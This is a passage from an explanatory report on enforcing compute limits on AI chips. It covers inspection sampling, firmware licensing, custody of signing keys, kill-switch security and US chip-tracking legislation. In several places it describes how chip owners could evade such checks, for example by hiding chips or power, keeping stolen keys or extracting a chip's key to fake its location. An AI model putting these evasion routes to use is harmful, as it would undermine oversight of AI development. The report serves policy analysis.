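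All these figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they miss half of them, the chance of discovery with 100 altered chips and a sample of 300 falls from 95 to 78 percent, and restoring it to 95 percent takes a sample of about 600. Tamper-evident packaging makes the check more reliable and much cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the check as easy if the chips are tamper-evident. Otherwise inspectors may have to cut chips open, and a sample of 300 would destroy 3 percent of the data centre's chips at each visit.

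The owner must also not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, or be able to swap those chips before the visit. Even then, a random sample won't reveal a weakness that every chip had when it left the factory, unless the inspectors have a trusted design to compare the chips with.

Sampling can't find chips missing from the list either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data centre's power use with what its declared chips should need. This works better for detecting large numbers of undeclared chips than small ones. Ten thousand H100 cards at 350 watts each draw 3.5 megawatts, and 100 undeclared cards would add only 1 percent, which could be indistinguishable from normal variation.

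Owners could also hide part of the power supply, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspectors may need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. It also proposes letting owners examine a random sample of the inspectors' measuring devices for unauthorised functions, an idea it takes from the IAEA.

Scher and colleagues expect a treaty to need a combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips. If these can't provide enough assurance about some hardware, their draft agreement requires the owner to switch it off, with continued checks that it stays off. That would be expensive for the owner, but inspectors could enforce it without any of the on-chip mechanisms that Ansari considers immature.

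## Putting a limit into service: installed chips, keys and law

A tested design for a compute limit would still have to get onto chips already in use. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the end of 2025, and apparently none of the chips has a compute cap. Someone would have to persuade or force their owners to accept one. Someone would also have to hold the keys that sign the firmware and licences.

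### Firmware updates and replacement

A firmware update is far cheaper than new hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, on an update that would let NVIDIA's chips prove roughly where they are. The update might cost less than $1 million to roll out and take as little as six months, while major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. James Petrie, who designed the firmware licensing scheme described earlier, told Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows the key needed for this is already inside the processors.

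These estimates are for location checks, and a licence check would need more new code. Even so, new chips would cost far more. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Malaysian trade records valued 17,544 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at about $787 million. At that price, 10,000 new chips would cost around $450 million, although an owner replacing H100s would need fewer because each GB300 is faster.

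NVIDIA can write and sign an update, but it can't install it on someone else's machine. A government can order companies on its territory to install the update, but abroad it needs the local government's help or the chip maker's commercial leverage. NVIDIA could make the update a condition of support or further sales, or include it in every new driver. Owners content with their old software could still decline, and they may be the ones it is most important to cap.

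The regulator would also need proof of installation, which remote attestation can supply if the report includes the chip's minimum firmware version. The Ampere cards that NVIDIA sold without the CEC security chip can't produce such a report, so inspectors would have to visit them or the owner replace them. Isolated clusters also need visits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that the Chip Security Act, a US bill on locating exported chips, would allow periodic audits at offline sites.

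### How long old chips matter

If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, chips without the limit will soon be a small share of the total. That would make them unimportant in a race to build the most capable model, but how well a fixed cap works depends on their total computing power, which shrinks only as the chips break or their owners scrap them.

If a tenth of the 2025 stock went out of use each year (an invented rate), the chips remaining after five years would still equal 9.3 million H100s. Any 10,000 of those could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

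Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so companies have a reason to retire old ones. But they may sell the old chips instead of scrapping them, and a second-hand buyer is less likely to be on a regulator's list. A government could try to control this through the terms of sale. In January 2026, US officials drafting terms for H200 exports to China wanted conditions on what happens to the chips at the end of their life, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. NVIDIA pushed to limit those conditions to chips already under export controls.

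### Who holds the keys

Offline licensing depends on two private keys. The regulator uses one to sign licences, and the chip maker uses the other to sign firmware. The firmware key is more powerful because its holder can remove the licence check.

Leaving both keys with the chip maker would be simplest, but the maker earns money by selling chips and may be reluctant to switch them off. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished in The Business Times, found that about three dozen of NVIDIA's 42,000 employees worked on global trade compliance. According to shipping records, technology containing NVIDIA chips worth more than $800 million went to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, after NVIDIA says it had blocked sales to the company. This evidence concerns sales rather than keys, but a company that struggled to enforce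 its own block list is a doubtful choice to hold both keys.

A regulator that holds the licence key alone has different incentives, but a single theft or political decision can still undermine the scheme. The alternative is a threshold signature, in which several parties each hold a share of the key and a licence is valid only if a minimum number of them take part in signing it.

| Arrangement | Shares a thief needs to forge licences | Refusals that stop all renewals |
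|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 |
| Two holders, both must sign | 2 | 1 |
| Two holders, either can sign | 1 | 2 |
| Five holders, any three must sign | 3 | 3 |
| Five holders, all must sign | 5 | 1 |

If each holder has a 2 percent chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three of the five shares that year is about one in 13,000. The thefts might not be independent, though. If all five holders run the same signing software, one flaw could expose every share.

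Chips already in use accept firmware with an ordinary NVIDIA signature. A threshold scheme can produce such a signature, so NVIDIA could in principle split its existing key into shares held by several parties without changing any hardware. But it could never prove that it hadn't kept a copy of the whole key. For future chips, the parties could generate the shares jointly, so that nobody ever holds the complete key.

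### Theft, error and refusal to renew

If someone steals the licence key, the remedy is new firmware with a different public key. But an owner who has the stolen key can ignore the update, because the old firmware will keep accepting forged licences. The regulator would then have to look for chips that run without an official licence or stop sending attestation reports.

A stolen firmware key is worse, because the chip maker can recover only if it built in a way to revoke the key and switch to a spare. The Ampere cards without CEC have no way to do this.

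Mistakes are probably more common than thefts. Suppose 10,000 chips use 18-day licences whose expiry dates are spread evenly, no chip has a spare licence, and the signing service fails for one day. About 560 chips would stop. If all 10,000 were training one model, the rest would probably have to wait for them.

A grace period would prevent this, but it would also permit computation that nobody has authorised. With three days of grace, the same 10,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation could perform another 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the earlier example. Spare licences have the same drawback. The regulator could reduce this drawback by counting the grace period against the next licence.

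A deliberate refusal to renew a licence needs a legal process with stated reasons, a deadline and a right to appeal. The process has to be quick, because a chip whose licence has expired stays off while the owner appeals. If the law instead lets the chip run during the appeal, the owner could finish a prohibited training run before the decision.

### Kill switches and backdoors

In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China raised concerns about security risks in the H20, the slower accelerator NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, and Chinese authorities summoned the company to confirm that the chip had no backdoors. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* recounts this and quotes "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", a post in which NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Freedom Bunker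 reports that Reber also argued that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers.

The security argument is serious because an off-switch that works on every accelerator of one type gives an attacker a single way to stop a large part of a country's computing. An offline licence removes part of the danger, because the chip doesn't accept shutdown commands. But an attacker could still disable the signing service and wait for the licences to expire. A flaw in the code that checks licences would also be present on every chip, including those in hospitals and power companies.

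Reber's phrase is about secret backdoors, but a compute limit wouldn't have to be secret. A government could publish the design and pay outsiders to look for flaws. This helps, but they might not find the flaws in time.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Officials repeatedly said that it was secure, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, revealed a major design flaw that let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center incorrectly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. The Clipper chip is better evidence that a mandated control can fail to control its users than that it lets criminals in. That failure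 still matters for a compute cap, which is meant to limit what users can do.

### Coercion by the issuing state

A country that buys licensed chips depends on whoever renews the licences. In a trade dispute, the issuing government could threaten to withhold renewals, or actually withhold them and stop the buyer's data centres within weeks. A promise to use this power only to enforce the cap may not reassure the buyer, since a later government could break it.

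Leaving licence renewals to the chip maker wouldn't necessarily protect them from political pressure. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed NVIDIA's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after he resigned in November, and the board did so. A president with that much influence over the company could presumably also ask it to refuse licences.

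Threshold signatures offer a partial answer, but they involve a trade-off between enforcing the cap and protecting the buyer from coercion. If the buyer's government can issue licences on its own, nobody can coerce it by withholding them or hold it to the cap. A seller's government that can block every licence can enforce the cap, but it can also use that power to threaten the buyer. If each licence needs signatures from any three of five key holders, neither government can issue or block licences alone, provided each holds one share and the other three belong to parties that both trust. The governments would have to find those parties through diplomacy.

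### Lost sales

Customers may prefer chips without a limit. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He fears the chip bills now before Congress will have the same effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

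The satellite example shows that buyers and suppliers can work around American rules. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence about limits on chips, because US export controls already kept NVIDIA's best products out of China during that period.

Six companies that track sensitive shipments argue the opposite, that the Chip Security Act would make American chip makers more competitive, according to an NBC News report in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These companies stand to gain business from the law. A better reply is that customers have few equally good chips to switch to. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer in 2025 that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could produce, though this argument weakens as Chinese chips improve. A compute cap could also reduce sales more than location tracking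 would, because tracking leaves the customer's computing power intact.

### Privacy

A location check reveals fairly little. The regulator learns the maximum distance between a chip and a server. According to Transformer, the check does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data on it.

Licensing reveals more about a company's operations. Under Petrie's design, chips need permission each time they start, so the regulator would learn how many chips a company runs and when they restart. Detailed meter readings could also show competitors or spies when a company begins a large training run. The FlexHEG proposal reduces that risk by certifying only that a total is below the cap. The regulator would still learn chip counts and restart times, since it has to know which chip it is licensing.

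### Location checks and Fleet Intelligence

The location checks mentioned earlier, which time a chip's signed reply to a server, are precise enough for export controls. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because congestion or an indirect cable route could also cause the delay. GPS is less suitable because, according to Transformer, its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

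IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is much more than the estimate Ansari cites, but small compared with the value of the chips. The method fails if an owner extracts a chip's key, because a computer in the right country could then respond in place of a chip somewhere else.

NVIDIA sells a product that does something similar, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025. In a statement to Reuters quoted by PC Gamer, NVIDIA described it as a "customer-installed software agent" that monitors the health and inventory of a company's GPUs. Reuters' sources said the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers and uses the chips' confidential-computing features. NVIDIA planned to support Blackwell GPUs first because they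 have more security features than older chips.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Reports of the announcement don't say when the requirement will start. If all of those GPUs were B200s, they would equal about 225,000 H100s in computing power, or 1.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

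The agent is software that runs on the customer's server, above the driver, although TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* calls the requirement a "hardware installation" in its subheading. The agent relies on lower layers for evidence, since the chip's security hardware signs the statement of identity. The customer can remove the agent as easily as any other program, but NVIDIA could notice that the reports had stopped, and it plans to check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar notes that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties.

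Fleet Intelligence doesn't limit compute. A chip in an approved data centre can run at full speed for years, and the tool would report that it is genuine and in the right country. The tool could still help enforce a cap, because a regulator needs a list of chips and their locations before it can add up their computation or choose a sample to inspect.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both US parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on covered chips within 180 days of enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chip makers would have to report credible information about diverted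 chips and that the Commerce Department would study further safeguards.

The bill allows for different methods. Infobae, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it connects to a network. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September that the signals would be the cheapest method. They are also the hardest to evade, according to MIT Technology Review.

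In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted by Townhall. According to former staffers who spoke to Semafor, as reported by Freedom Bunker, NVIDIA told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fake.

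But Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private that of course they could do it, but "never put anything in writing". NVIDIA didn't confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to working prototypes on H100s and complains that trade associations won't accept any deployment without proof at global scale, which would itself require deployment.

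NVIDIA's decision in November makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. It is weaker evidence about whether they can withstand a determined smuggler, and it is no evidence about whether a compute limit would work, because Fleet Intelligence does not include one.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act by November, though Infobae described the Senate as still considering it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put the Act into the final version, which House and Senate negotiators had been working out. At that point, the final text hadn't been released and Congress still had to pass it. Congress has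 passed such a bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

According to Eastland, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip.

### Foster's licensing bill and the state of the law

Foster has wanted such a switch from the beginning. In 2025, he planned a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. He now says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting, but ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* describes an active licence as a condition for the chip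 to operate at all. A check made only when a chip connects to a network would not affect a chip in an isolated data centre.

As of early December 2026, no law appears to require a FLOP limit in hardware. The compute thresholds in EU and California law trigger duties for developers but don't require anything of the chip. A Commerce Department rule from November restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres, but doesn't limit how much those chips may compute. The Chip Security Act wouldn't impose a FLOP limit either.

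Foster's bill would come closest, although according to published accounts it concerns whether a chip may run and would not limit how much work it does. If chips had to check a signed licence, a later rule could add an allowance of clock cycles to that licence, as in Petrie's design, provided the chips also had a secure meter.
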